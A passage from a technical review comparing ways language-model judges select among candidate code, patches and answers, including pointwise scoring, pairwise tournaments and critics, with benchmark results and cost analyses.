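The 5.2-point advantage reported for a single evaluation disappears when ties are broken at random. The expected scores came from a weaker model, which may have offset some of the benefit of using probabilities. Still, a developer with access only to GPT-5.5's stated scores would have lost nothing in this test by breaking ties at random.

### Results on agent benchmarks

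In their main experiments, Kwok and colleagues used 20 levels and evaluated each pair 24 times, eight times on each of three criteria. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at every task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real software projects, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 each made one attempt at every issue.

| Benchmark | Single attempt | LLM-as-a-Verifier | Oracle | Recovery |
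|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, improved results even though it was older than the models whose work it chose between. But the gains were small in absolute terms. The 3.4-point gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to three of its 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, always using Claude Opus 4.5, the best single model, would have solved 76.8% of issues, and selection added only 1.4 points, or seven issues.

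Other pools gave similar improvements. In an earlier version of the work, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 86.4% with a different agent framework. In the later paper, the same model's score rose from 74.7% to 79.4% with a third framework. Outside programming, the method raised success on simulated medical-record tasks from 70.2% to 73.3%. On pairs of robot videos, it identified the run with more progress 87.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for whole-number scores.

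These figures show that selection helps, but most of them do not compare LLM-as-a-Verifier with simpler judging formats. One experiment made that comparison on the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite. A single attempt solved 23.5% of them, pointwise scoring 29.7%, V1-Infer 31.0% and LLM-as-a-Verifier 33.0%. LLM-as-a-Verifier solved about six more issues than V1-Infer while using two comparisons per candidate instead of three. Pointwise scoring used only one call per candidate, so part of its deficit may come from fewer evaluations.

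### Comparing code by criterion

Scoring and comparison can also mix within a list of criteria. The judge can check each program separately against every criterion and add up the results, or compare the two programs on each criterion and then weigh the verdicts. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tested both on BigCodeReward, a collection of human preferences between pieces of code. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, also saw outputs, screenshots and other evidence from running the code, and predicted whether people preferred the first program, the second or neither.

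| Method | Agreement with human preference |
|---|---|
| One overall comparison | 60.4% |
| Criteria checked separately for each program (best of five methods) | 55.0% |
| Programs compared on each criterion | 61.8% |
| One overall comparison with guidance on human preferences | 64.4% |
| Full CriterAlign method | 66.3% |

Checking criteria separately did worse than asking for one overall verdict, and the way the system combined the results does not explain the gap. Agreement was only 51% to 53% even when the separate checks went to a final judge that compared both programs, as in the comparative version. However, the separate checks allowed only yes or no for each criterion, so they could not record that one program met a criterion better than another when both got a "yes". Graded scores might have closed some of the gap.

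CriterAlign adds several steps to the comparative version. If two programs tie on a criterion, a model splits that criterion into up to two narrower ones. The judge then repeats each comparison in the opposite order, and the system discards any verdict that changes. This filter greatly reduced position bias. Before filtering, 44.4% of verdicts favoured the first program and 31.5% the second. Afterwards, the shares were 40.3% and 42.0%. The method takes a lot of compute because each pair has about 20 criteria before filtering, and the judge applies each one in both orders.

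Much of the final gain came from written guidance on what people tend to prefer, which another model derived from examples with known human votes. With this guidance, one overall comparison reached 64.4%, and the elaborate procedure added only two points more. On WebDevJudge, a set of preferences about web pages, the criteria helped more on their own. Without guidance, the comparative method reached 68.0%, one overall comparison 65.0% and separate checks 61.1%.

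An example from the paper shows why results on preference may not carry over to correctness. The task was to print Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. One overall comparison favoured the first program for its simplicity. CriterAlign favoured the second, mainly for its coloured output, its treatment of the edges and its stable layout. But the first program returns the wrong value for three of the eight neighbourhoods, so from a single live cell it draws a diagonal line instead of the Rule 30 triangle. The paper's account of the two judgments does not mention this error. CriterAlign also credited the second program with letting users change the number of generations while it runs, which neither program does.

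### Aspects in a tournament

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, used single-elimination tournaments to select from pools of eight candidates. In each match, five judges compare the two candidates, each judge on a different aspect such as logical soundness or domain knowledge. A judge may abstain, and the candidate with more votes advances. The experiments covered competition mathematics, difficult multiple-choice questions and chess, but not code generation.

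The experiments test whether the benefit comes from the comparison or the aspects. In one alternative, the same five judges approved or rejected each candidate separately, and the candidate with the most approvals won. Another kept the tournament but took five votes per match on which solution was better overall. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when GPT-5.2 wrote the candidates and judges based on GPT-5-mini chose among them.

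| Task | Separate approval by aspect | Overall comparison, five votes | Comparison by aspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 78.0 | 69.3 | 82.7 |
| HMMT mathematics | 36.6 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.7 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| Valid chess moves | 62.0 | 61.7 | 70.0 |

Comparison by aspect did best on all four tasks, though it led separate yes-or-no checks by only three problems on HMMT. The separate checks did better than an overall comparison here but worse than one in CriterAlign, perhaps because the tasks differ. An aspect such as logical soundness bears directly on whether a mathematical solution is right, while people's preferences between programs depend on trade-offs that separate checks cannot express. If so, functional correctness of code should resemble the mathematics more than the preference data, but neither experiment used hidden tests to grade the choice of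 a program.

With eight candidates and five judges, separate approval takes 40 calls. The tournament takes 70, because each judge compares the programs in all seven matches in both orders, and it can use up to about four times as many input tokens. Guan and Du could probably have halved the tournament's calls by having each judge compare each pair once, in a random order. Their system assigns a judge's vote at random when its verdicts in the two orders disagree, which makes two calls no more accurate than one in a random order.

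## Experiments that test both formulations on the same problems

In several experiments, the same judge scored candidates one at a time and also compared them in pairs. On contest programs, comparing pairs was more accurate than scoring each program once. The two methods were about equally accurate when individual scoring had the same budget as comparison and averaged repeated scores.

### Pairs with one correct program

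Jiang and colleagues built CodeJudgeBench from 1,055 contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. Seven language models wrote several programs for each problem, and unit tests showed which ones were correct. For each model and problem, the researchers randomly picked one correct and one faulty program, skipping problems where the model's programs were all correct or all faulty. This gave 2,103 pairs. The benchmark also has 2,409 pairs of bug fixes and 840 pairs of unit tests.

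The judges had to pick one program from each pair. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the average over the two, so a judge that always chose the first program would score 50%. The table shows results for seven of the 26 judges on the 2,103 pairs of programs.

| Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 90.0% | 62.2% | 82.0% |
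| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.6% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 79.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.1% | 89.7% | 49.3% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.5% | 78.1% | 47.8% | 71.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95.2% | 76.9% | 36.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.6% | 61.8% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Self-Taught 70B | 72.1% | 60.6% | 42.9% | 57.4% |

Models that reason at length before answering did best. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, easily beat Self-Taught 70B, a much larger model that Meta trained specifically for judging. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

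Accuracy on hard pairs is low partly because of how Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty. They sorted the pairs by how many of the strongest judges got them right, so the hard pairs are those that good judges failed on. Even so, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored well below chance on these pairs, which means it often preferred the faulty program consistently, and more votes from the same judge would not fix that.

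Accuracy also depended on which model had written the programs. QwQ-32B was right on 88% of pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 66% of pairs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. One likely reason is that a stronger coding model fails mainly on harder problems and makes subtler mistakes. A developer should therefore test a judge on programs from the model that will write the candidates.

Some judges' accuracy changed by up to 14 percentage points depending on whether the correct program came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on all three kinds of task when the correct program came second. Qwen3-32B did better with the correct program first when judging new programs, but with it second when judging bug fixes. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sensitive to order.

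Accuracy depended less on how much of the programmer model's response the judges read. Averaged over twelve judges, it was 71.4% when they read the whole response, 70.3% when they read only the code, and 69.3% when they read the code without comments. In the version of the study published in 2026, Jiang and colleagues report that misleading comments and renamed variables also affect judges.

### A strict test with five programs

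Jiang and colleagues also tested the judges on sets of five programs per problem. A judge passed only if it preferred a correct program to every faulty one in the set. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 81.9% of the time on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 42.5% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result on the Gemini programs, at 44.3%.

These scores are not selection rates, because a single wrong verdict counts as failure in this test, whereas a program can lose once in a round robin and still win. Of the 256 problems with Gemini programs, 158 had four correct programs out of five, so choosing at random from each set of five would solve between 61% and 65% of the problems, well above the best judge's pass rate.

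The test shows that judges with similar accuracy on pairs can differ in ways that matter in a larger pool. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy on pairs (72.9% and 72.4%), but on the Gemini programs AceReason passed the strict test 29.9% of the time and Qwen 37.2%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to AceReason's position bias. They did not run this test with separate scores.

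### Counting ties as half

In the direct comparison of formats, ten open-weight models scored each program in a pair separately on a scale of 1 to 5. About half of the pairs ended in a tie. QwQ-32B, for example, scored the correct program higher in 46.1% of pairs, the faulty one higher in 7.3%, and both the same in 46.6%.

The gap between QwQ's 46.1% accuracy with separate scores and its 76.9% pairwise accuracy exaggerates the advantage of comparison, because the lower figure counts ties as failures. Counting each tie as half a success, the average result of a random choice, raises that figure to about 69%.

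The two figures also come from different samples. The percentages for separate scores are consistent with a sample of 1,011 pairs, the number written by three of the seven models, whereas the main pairwise results cover all 2,103. Jiang and colleagues also report pairwise results on those three models' programs for five of the ten judges, which allows a fairer comparison. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, with the pairwise results weighted by the number of pairs from each model.

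| Judge | Correct program scored higher | Tie | Separate scores, ties as half | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder-14B | 27.1% | 56.3% | 55.2% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7% | 51.6% | 64.5% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5% | 46.9% | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 49.2% | 64.0% | 74.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 46.1% | 46.6% | 69.4% | 75.8% |

Comparison is still more accurate for all five judges, by 6 to 11 points. For QwQ, the difference seems to come mainly from the ties. When its separate scores differed, the correct program had the higher score 86% of the time. If comparison left those decisions unchanged, it would have to be right on about 64% of the tied pairs to reach 75.8%. QwQ evidently had some information about these pairs that its scores from 1 to 5 did not capture. A finer scale or expected scores might have recovered part of this information without showing QwQ both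 programs together, but the experiment tested neither.

Ties do not explain the result for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Its accuracy with separate scores is about 45% when ties count as half, compared with 67% for pairwise comparison on the full set of 2,103 pairs. When its separate scores differed, they favoured the correct program only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. The cause must be systematic, such as a misreading of the scale or a bias against some feature common in correct programs. No pairwise result on the smaller set is available for this judge, so the size of the gap between the two methods is less certain.

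### Choosing from sixteen programs

Singh and colleagues tested the two formats on the full task of choosing one program from a pool. The same model wrote sixteen programs for each contest problem and then judged them. Both formats used ratings from 1 to 10 and nearly identical instructions. Scoring programs one at a time took one call per program, while V1-Infer, their Swiss-style tournament, used as many as 48 comparisons.

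On the 165 problems in CodeContests, comparing pairs raised the share solved by GPT-OSS-20B from 66.1% to 73.3%, or twelve more problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved from 39.4% to 46.1%, or eleven more. On 279 LiveCodeBench problems, the gains were 8.6 points for GPT-OSS and 4.3 points for Qwen. The advantage is fairly consistent, although each result comes from a modest number of problems.

Selection helped most on hard problems. On a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-OSS solved 99.3% of the easy ones with a single attempt, which left almost nothing to gain. On the hard ones, V1-Infer raised the share solved from 40.2% to 63.9%. These gains are over a single attempt, not over scoring candidates one at a time.

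The two formats used different amounts of compute, so Singh and colleagues also compared them with a fixed total of 64 model calls, including those that wrote the programs. Pairwise comparison used 16 calls to write programs and 48 to compare them, while separate scoring used 32 to write programs and 32 to score each one once. With Qwen, pairwise comparison solved about 45% of problems on average across the code benchmarks, and separate scoring solved about 33%.

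This test matches the number of calls, but it spends the extra calls for separate scoring on more candidates. If the judge gives most programs full marks, those candidates only add to the ties. The same 64 calls could have generated sixteen programs and scored each one three times, but Singh and colleagues never averaged repeated scores for the same program. With V1-Infer, 48 comparisons produce 96 ratings, or six per program on average. The results therefore do not show how much of the gain comes from judging programs in pairs and how much from having more ratings.

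Scoring each program several times might have broken some of the ties in the problems about divisibility groups and substrings, where most programs scored 10 out of 10, but only if the judge noticed the programs' faults some of the time.

In another case, individual scoring produced no tie but rated a faulty program above the correct one. The task was to convert blocks of zeros and ones in a string to get as many ones as possible. Only one of the sixteen programs was correct, and it scored 8, while a program that mishandled the ends of the string scored 10. Pairwise comparison ranked the correct program first, with a perfect weighted win rate.

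A similar example in the paper is harder to interpret. Two programs for splitting a list into three parts passed the tests but scored only 3 and 4 when judged separately, while a faulty one scored 6. Pairwise comparison chose one of the two that passed. But the code printed for that program tries every pair of split points and builds a new set for each. This would take far too long on the longest lists the task allows, which have 300,000 numbers. Either the printed code differs from the code that was tested, or the tests were too weak to reveal the problem.

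### Training a model to write and judge

Singh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write and judge programs at the same time. One version learned to judge programs in pairs and another to judge them one at a time. For each training problem, the model wrote four programs and made four judgments.

The pairwise version earned its judging reward by rating both programs in a pair accurately:

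$$r = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\big(|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\big)\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big)$$

Here vᵢ is the rating of program i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and yᵢ is 1 if the program passed the tests and 0 otherwise. A rating gets no reward if it differs from yᵢ by more than 0.2. For example, a judge that gives 0.9 to a correct program and 0.3 to a faulty one ranks them correctly, but its reward is only 0.45 because the second rating is too high. The separate version used the same rule for one program at a time. Both versions therefore learned to give absolute ratings, although the pairwise version saw two programs at once.

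The cutoff of 0.2 prevents the model from earning partial reward by giving every program 0.5. The pairwise judge's training also excluded pairs in which both programs were faulty, because the model could otherwise have learned to write empty programs and earn an easy reward for rejecting them.

After training, the pairwise version solved 53.9% of the 279 LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 47.4% for the separate version. The pairwise version also led by 6.8 points on the newer LiveCodeBench set and by 7.3 points on CodeContests. It again had more ratings, because it used two comparisons per program while the separate version scored each program once.

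The pairwise version leads partly because it writes better programs. On CodeContests, its single attempts were about six points more accurate than those of the separate version, so better selection can explain little of the 7.3-point difference. Its single attempts were also 2.7 to 8.7 points more accurate than those of a model trained only to write programs, even though it wrote half as many programs during training. These results are good reasons to train on pairs, but they are not clean evidence that a pairwise judge selects better.

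### An audit on chat answers

In Landesberg's tests on chat answers, comparing pairs did much better than scoring answers one at a time in one test and worse in another. The main data set has 5,000 prompts, each with four ordinary answers, and a reference score for every answer. GPT-5 scored each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

To separate agreement about prompts from the ranking of answers, the audit splits each score into the average for the prompt and the answer's deviation from that average:

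$$S_{x,i} = \mu^S_x + \varepsilon^S_{x,i}, \qquad O_{x,i} = \mu^O_x + \varepsilon^O_{x,i}$$

The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 over all answers (the global correlation) and 0.27 within prompts, where only each answer's deviation from the prompt's mean is compared. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores, and agreement about these differences raised the global correlation.

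The two correlations were closer on 512 mathematics problems, where each answer is either right or wrong, as with code. The global correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, but recovery was still only about 30%.

Landesberg then compared the two formats on 7,000 pairs of chat answers. The pairwise judge could declare a tie.

| Measure | Separate scores | Pairwise comparison |
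|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, without ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with the reference, ties as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the gain came from pairs on which the separate scores tied. The reference scores favoured one answer in 3,662 of these pairs, and comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time. About 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the test easier, but both formats were tested on the same pairs.

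With four answers per prompt, the results were less clear. Landesberg estimated a recovery of 51.3% from the pairwise verdicts already collected, compared with 20.7% for separate scores. But almost no prompt had verdicts for all six pairs, so Landesberg treated the estimate as exploratory and ran a complete round robin on a smaller sample.

| Judge and method | Calls per prompt | Recovery | Total tokens |
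|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, separate scores | 4 | 26.2% | 199,087 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, round robin | 6 | 12.3% | 478,549 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, four comparisons | 4 | 14.5% | not counted separately |
| GPT-5, separate scores | 4 | 79.8% | 180,389 |
| GPT-5, round robin | 6 | 68.6% | 370,950 |
| GPT-5, four comparisons | 4 | 73.2% | not counted separately |

The round robin did worse than separate scoring for both judges, even though it used at least twice as many tokens. Landesberg describes the four-comparison version as matching the token budget of separate scoring, but four of the six comparisons would use about two-thirds of the round robin's tokens, or roughly 319,000 for GPT-4.1-mini. Comparison therefore probably did worse than separate scoring even with a larger token budget.

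The gaps of 14 and 11 points could be due to chance, because GPT-4.1-mini judged only 100 prompts and GPT-5 only 40. In the main test, with 5,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for recovery extended about two points in each direction. If only the sample size changed, it would extend about 16 points with 100 prompts and 25 with 40. Both formats used the same prompts, so the differences between them are somewhat more reliable than these intervals suggest.

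The tests also seem to differ in more than format. With separate scores, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% here and 21.0% in the main test, a difference too large to be explained by sampling. The answers, the reference scores or both may have differed. In the main data, adding the deliberately bad answers to the pool was enough to raise recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%.

Chat scores also put a round robin at a disadvantage that it does not have with pass-or-fail labels. A round robin counts wins and ignores how much better one answer is than another, but recovery on chat depends on the size of that difference. A round robin that often picks the best answer but occasionally picks a very poor one can therefore have low recovery. With code, every faulty program counts as equally wrong.

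Landesberg also averaged five separate scores per answer on 500 prompts. This cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two answers when their scores were close gave 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

### Equal spending on contest programs

In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) ran the test missing from the V1 experiments, averaging repeated scores of candidates judged one at a time and comparing the two formats by dollar cost. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B each wrote 128 candidates per problem and judged them. The code problems were the same 131 from LiveCodeBench on which Singh and colleagues had tested GPT-OSS-20B.

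Researchers compared averaged separate scores and V1-Infer with SCORPIO, a new method that rates programs in groups of four. SCORPIO shuffles the pool into random groups, has the judge rate each group in a single prompt, and repeats this with new groups. The program with the highest average rating wins. Rating each of 128 programs once takes 128 calls with separate scoring, 64 in pairs and 32 in groups of four. Larger groups need longer prompts, but the judge starts its reasoning once per group instead of once per program.

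The cost covered all input and output tokens, including those used to write the candidates. Each method's judging budget was capped at the cost of three rounds of separate scoring. On the code problems, all three methods reached about the same peak accuracy. With GPT-OSS, SCORPIO matched the better of the other two at 18% lower cost. Judging groups of four had a clearer advantage on competition mathematics and puzzles, where SCORPIO's peak accuracy was two to seven points higher than that of the best alternative.

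This is the most direct evidence on the two formats at equal cost, and it suggests that much of V1-Infer's earlier lead on contest code came from more ratings per program. The experiments differ, however, because the pools here were eight times as large and the comparison budget was set in dollars.

### Errors that repeated scores leave behind

To explain why accuracy levels off, Buvanesh and colleagues looked at how often a faulty program scores at least as high as a correct one. If this happens with probability p for a given pair, the error splits into two parts:

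$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

They call the first part squared bias and the second variance. Variance is large when the judge's ranking of the two programs changes from one run to the next, and zero when the ranking is always the same, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose a judge misranks each of three pairs 30% of the time and a fourth pair 70% of the time. Its average error is 40%, of which 19 points are squared bias and 21 are variance. Averaging enough scores leaves only the fourth pair misranked, so the error falls to 25%, all of it bias.

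In experiments with SCORPIO, variance kept falling as the number of rounds grew, while bias levelled off. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the remaining error, depending on the model and task. Averaged over both models and all three tasks, the final choice was still 14.3 points less accurate than an oracle's.

Judges that saw several programs together showed less bias than judges that scored each program separately. Part of this difference may come from the measure, which counts a tie as a full error and so penalises judges that give many programs the same score. The measure also covers every pair in the pool, while selection depends mostly on the programs near the top. Both points may help explain why lower ranking error did not raise peak accuracy on code.

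Larger groups were not always better. On LiveCodeBench, groups of eight had more bias than smaller groups, perhaps because the judge had too many programs to keep track of. On the same problems, V1-Infer had less bias but more variance than SCORPIO. Buvanesh and colleagues think the variance comes from pairing programs that have similar scores, since such pairs are harder to judge consistently than random pairs.

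Repeated scoring did not remove a judge's error on one mathematics problem, which asked for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. The correct answer was 1/576, but one solution wrongly assumed that all three numbers were greater than one and got 576. When the judge scored this solution alone, it received 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 evaluations, so averaging would have changed almost nothing. It received only 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 evaluations when the judge scored it in random groups of four. In one of these groups, another solution gave the answer 1/576, which led the judge to check the assumption and reject it.

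### Why the results differ

The number of times the judge rates each candidate explains some of the disagreement between these studies, but not all of it.

| Test | Ratings or verdicts per candidate, separately | Ratings or verdicts per candidate, compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of contest programs | 1 | 1 | Comparison better by 6–11 points |
| Pools of 16 contest programs | 1 | up to 6 on average | Comparison better by 4–9 points |
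| Pools of 4 chat answers, round robin | 1 | 3 | Separate scores better, small sample |
| Pools of 128 contest programs | Equal spending on judging | Equal spending on judging | About the same peak accuracy |

On the pairs of contest programs, comparison did better than separate scoring, even though the judge evaluated each program only once in either format. Seeing two programs together therefore seems to help on code when the judge evaluates them only once. This advantage shrinks when separate scoring can average several evaluations, because averaging breaks many of the ties that comparison breaks. A developer who can run only one round of judging has more reason to compare programs than one who can run several.

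A tournament also uses part of its budget to compare two correct or two faulty programs. Tests on pairs leave these comparisons out, and separate scoring doesn't need them. A ten-point gain on selected pairs may therefore shrink or disappear when both methods choose from a whole pool with the same budget.

Results with newer judges are mixed. Outside code, Guan and Du tested three recent generators on five tasks, and their tournament by aspect did best in 14 of the 15 combinations. But the judges that assessed candidates one at a time could only approve or reject them, and they made fewer calls. Buvanesh and colleagues compared the two methods more fairly and found no difference between them in peak accuracy on code, though they used small open-weight models.

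The choice of judge mattered more than the format in several of these tests. Using separate scores on 500 chat prompts, Landesberg measured a recovery of 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, 47.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 69.4% for GPT-5.2. On contest problems, Buvanesh and colleagues kept the same programs, written by Qwen3.5-4B, and the same groups of four, but changed the judge. Qwen3.5-4B chose a correct program on 57.0% of problems, and GPT-OSS-20B did so on 71.6%.

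Adding a different judge can help even if it is no more accurate overall. Gemma-4-E4B had about the same bias as Qwen3.5-4B on these programs, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs that matched a correct program with a faulty one. Each was right on roughly half of those, so combining their ratings might correct some mistakes that repeated ratings from either judge alone would not.

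## Selecting patches and agent runs in real repositories

A contest program is self-contained, but most programming work changes existing code. In automated issue resolution, a language model receives a repository (a project's full set of files) and an issue, which describes a bug or requests a change. The model works as an agent, searching files, editing them and running commands over many steps. It finally produces a patch, usually shown as a diff that lists the lines added and removed. Hidden tests then check whether the patch solves the problem without breaking anything that worked before.

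*Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) points out that SWE-bench tasks don't give the agent tests that expose the bug, and a developer who has just received a bug report usually has none either. A system that writes several patches for one issue therefore needs another way to choose between them.

### Code outside the diff

Suppose an issue says that a program crashes when its settings file has no entry for `timeout`, and a judge compares two patches.

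```diff
# Patch A
 def get_timeout(config):
-    return int(config["timeout"])
+    return int(config.get("timeout", 0))

# Patch B
 def get_timeout(config):
-    return int(config["timeout"])
+    return int(config.get("timeout", 30))
```

Both patches stop the crash, and comparing them shows exactly where they differ. But which one is correct depends on a function in another file. If that function treats 0 as "no time limit", patch A may be what the project intends. If it treats 0 as a limit of zero seconds, patch A makes every connection fail. The issue and the two diffs don't give a judge enough information to tell which patch is correct.

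A faulty patch may also look right because it edits the right part of the code. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) analysed 16,758 agent runs and found that 60–69% of failed runs with two common agent frameworks had edited the correct functions. A judge can't catch these failures by checking where a patch edits the code.

### Eight patches per issue

Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested patch selection on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, eight times on each issue using mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent framework. They stored the eight patches for each issue and tested every selector on them.

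The judge received the first 2,000 characters of the issue and the first 8,000 characters of each patch. As a critic, it read one patch and answered yes or no to whether the patch would fix the failing test without breaking others. As a comparator, it read two patches and first wrote a hypothesis about the bug based on the issue alone. It then listed what each patch changed, whether the changes fitted the hypothesis and whether they affected anything unrelated, and chose A, B or a tie. A patch won a comparison only if the judge chose it in both orders of presentation.

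The full method used critics to filter patches before a round robin, as in the theorem, but one rejection did not necessarily eliminate a patch. Each patch received five critic votes and was eliminated only if too few were yes. If no patch passed the filter, the system returned the one with the most support from the critics.

This method produced the 76.4% reported earlier, compared with 67.0% for a single run and 79.0% for an oracle. The 78.3% recovery uses that single run, which was separate from the pool, as its baseline. Patches in the pool were correct 68.4% of the time on average, and using that figure as the baseline gives a recovery of 75%.

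The judge chose wrongly on only 13 of the 118 issues that the system failed to solve. The other 105 had no correct patch in the pool, so better judging could not have solved them. Writing sixteen patches instead of eight raised the oracle rate only to 79.2%, a gain of one issue.

### What the filter and the tournament contributed

The table shows how the result changed with the tournament rule and with the number of yes votes a patch needed. All the tests used five votes per pair.

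| Selector | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Round robin, no critics | 75.8% |
| Strict dominance, no critics | 75.8% |
| Sequential champion, no critics | 75.6% |
| Single elimination, no critics | 74.6% |
| Round robin after at least 1 or 2 yes votes out of 5 | 76.4% |
| Round robin after at least 3 or 4 yes votes | 76.2% |
| Round robin after 5 yes votes | 76.0% |

Comparing patches contributed more than filtering them with critics. A round robin without critics solved 379 issues, and the best filter added three. Requiring more yes votes added fewer, because the critics then began to reject correct patches. The headline figure of 76.4% matches the best of these thresholds, and it may be slightly too high because Sunkaraneni and colleagues tried them all on the same 500 issues.

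The next table shows estimated costs per issue, including about $0.90 for writing the eight patches.

| Judging method | Judge calls | Cost of judging | Total cost | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | $0 | $0.90 | 68.4% |
| Single elimination, three votes per match | 20 | $0.05 | $0.95 | 75.2% |
| Round robin, one vote per pair | 26 | $0.07 | $0.97 | 75.5% |
| Round robin, three votes per pair | 78 | $0.21 | $1.10 | 76.2% |
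| Five critics per patch, then three votes per pair | 107 | $0.35 | $1.25 | 76.4% |
| Round robin, fifteen votes per pair | 368 | $0.96 | $1.85 | 75.9% |

A complete round robin with one vote per pair cost seven cents, less than the eleven cents for one more run of the agent. Judging was cheap by comparison because the eight agent runs read about 15 million tokens per issue. In one typical setup, judging accounted for only 2.8% of all tokens. On mathematics problems, where solutions take few tokens to write, it accounted for 98%.

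The critics were expensive for what they added. Judging by the published totals, one critic call cost about 1.7 times as much as one comparison, because the judge wrote more before answering. But the published comparison costs may be too low, since eight patches form 28 pairs and a round robin in both orders should take 56 calls, not 26. Even at twice the published cost, a round robin with one vote per pair would cost only about 14 cents.

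Sunkaraneni and colleagues cite a result for Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, which also solved 76.4% of the issues at $1.05 each. Selection brought the small model to about the same accuracy at a similar cost, but the settings differed, so this doesn't establish which approach is cheaper.

### Critics alone as the pool grows

Critics that judged patches without comparing them benefited less from a larger pool than the comparator did. On SWE-bench Verified, their results levelled off sooner as the number of patches rose from one to eight.

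Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured the reason most closely on GSM-Plus, which contains math word problems rather than code. They drew smaller pools from eight stored answers per problem, so only the pool size changed. The recovery figures for the critics are calculated from the published success rates.

| Answers in the pool | Oracle | Critics alone | Comparison | Recovery, critics | Recovery, comparison | Ties for the critics' top score |
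|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.6% | 57.0% | 60.2% | 54% | 77% | 56% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 61.2% | 69.7% | 47% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 83.6% | 62.8% | 75.5% | 40% | 77% | 93% |

A single answer was correct 49.1% of the time. Going from four answers to eight raised the oracle rate by 8.6 points but the critics' success rate by only 1.6, because the critics almost always gave several answers the same top score. With eight answers, a majority vote on the final number was correct 66.9% of the time, which was better than the critics. The critics could only output yes or no, so the result shows the drawback of a coarse score more than a limit of judging answers one at a time.

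Even without this problem, a critic can fail to tell correct patches from faulty ones. When Qwen3.6-27B judged SWE-bench patches, it accepted 94% of the correct ones and 96% of the faulty ones. Filtering by its verdicts would remove a slightly larger share of the correct patches than of the faulty ones.

### Patches from other models

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also ran a round robin without critics on patches from three other models, with three votes per pair. They compared it with simple rules that need no judge, such as choosing the shortest patch or the one whose text is most similar to the others.

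| Patches written by | Random choice | Most similar | Shortest | Comparison | Oracle | Recovery, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 70.0% | 69.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 67.4% | 65.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 57.4% | 29.4% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 58% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 62.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% |

The oracle rates are fairly close, but recovery ranges from 27% to 69%, so a good result on one model's patches is weak evidence of a good result on another's. On Gemma's patches, both simple rules beat the judge, and so did always taking the first patch, which solved 61.8% of the issues. If the runs are independent, the first patch should be no better than average, so Gemma's later runs may have differed, for example by stopping early more often.

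Neither simple rule can safely replace a judge. Choosing the shortest patch worked well for Gemma but did far worse than random choice for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, perhaps because many of that model's failed runs left very short patches. Choosing by similarity was more reliable, beating random choice for all four models. Unlike a vote on identical text, it gives credit to patches that are nearly the same. Such near matches are more likely when each patch changes only a few lines of the same file.

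### Giving the judge the repository

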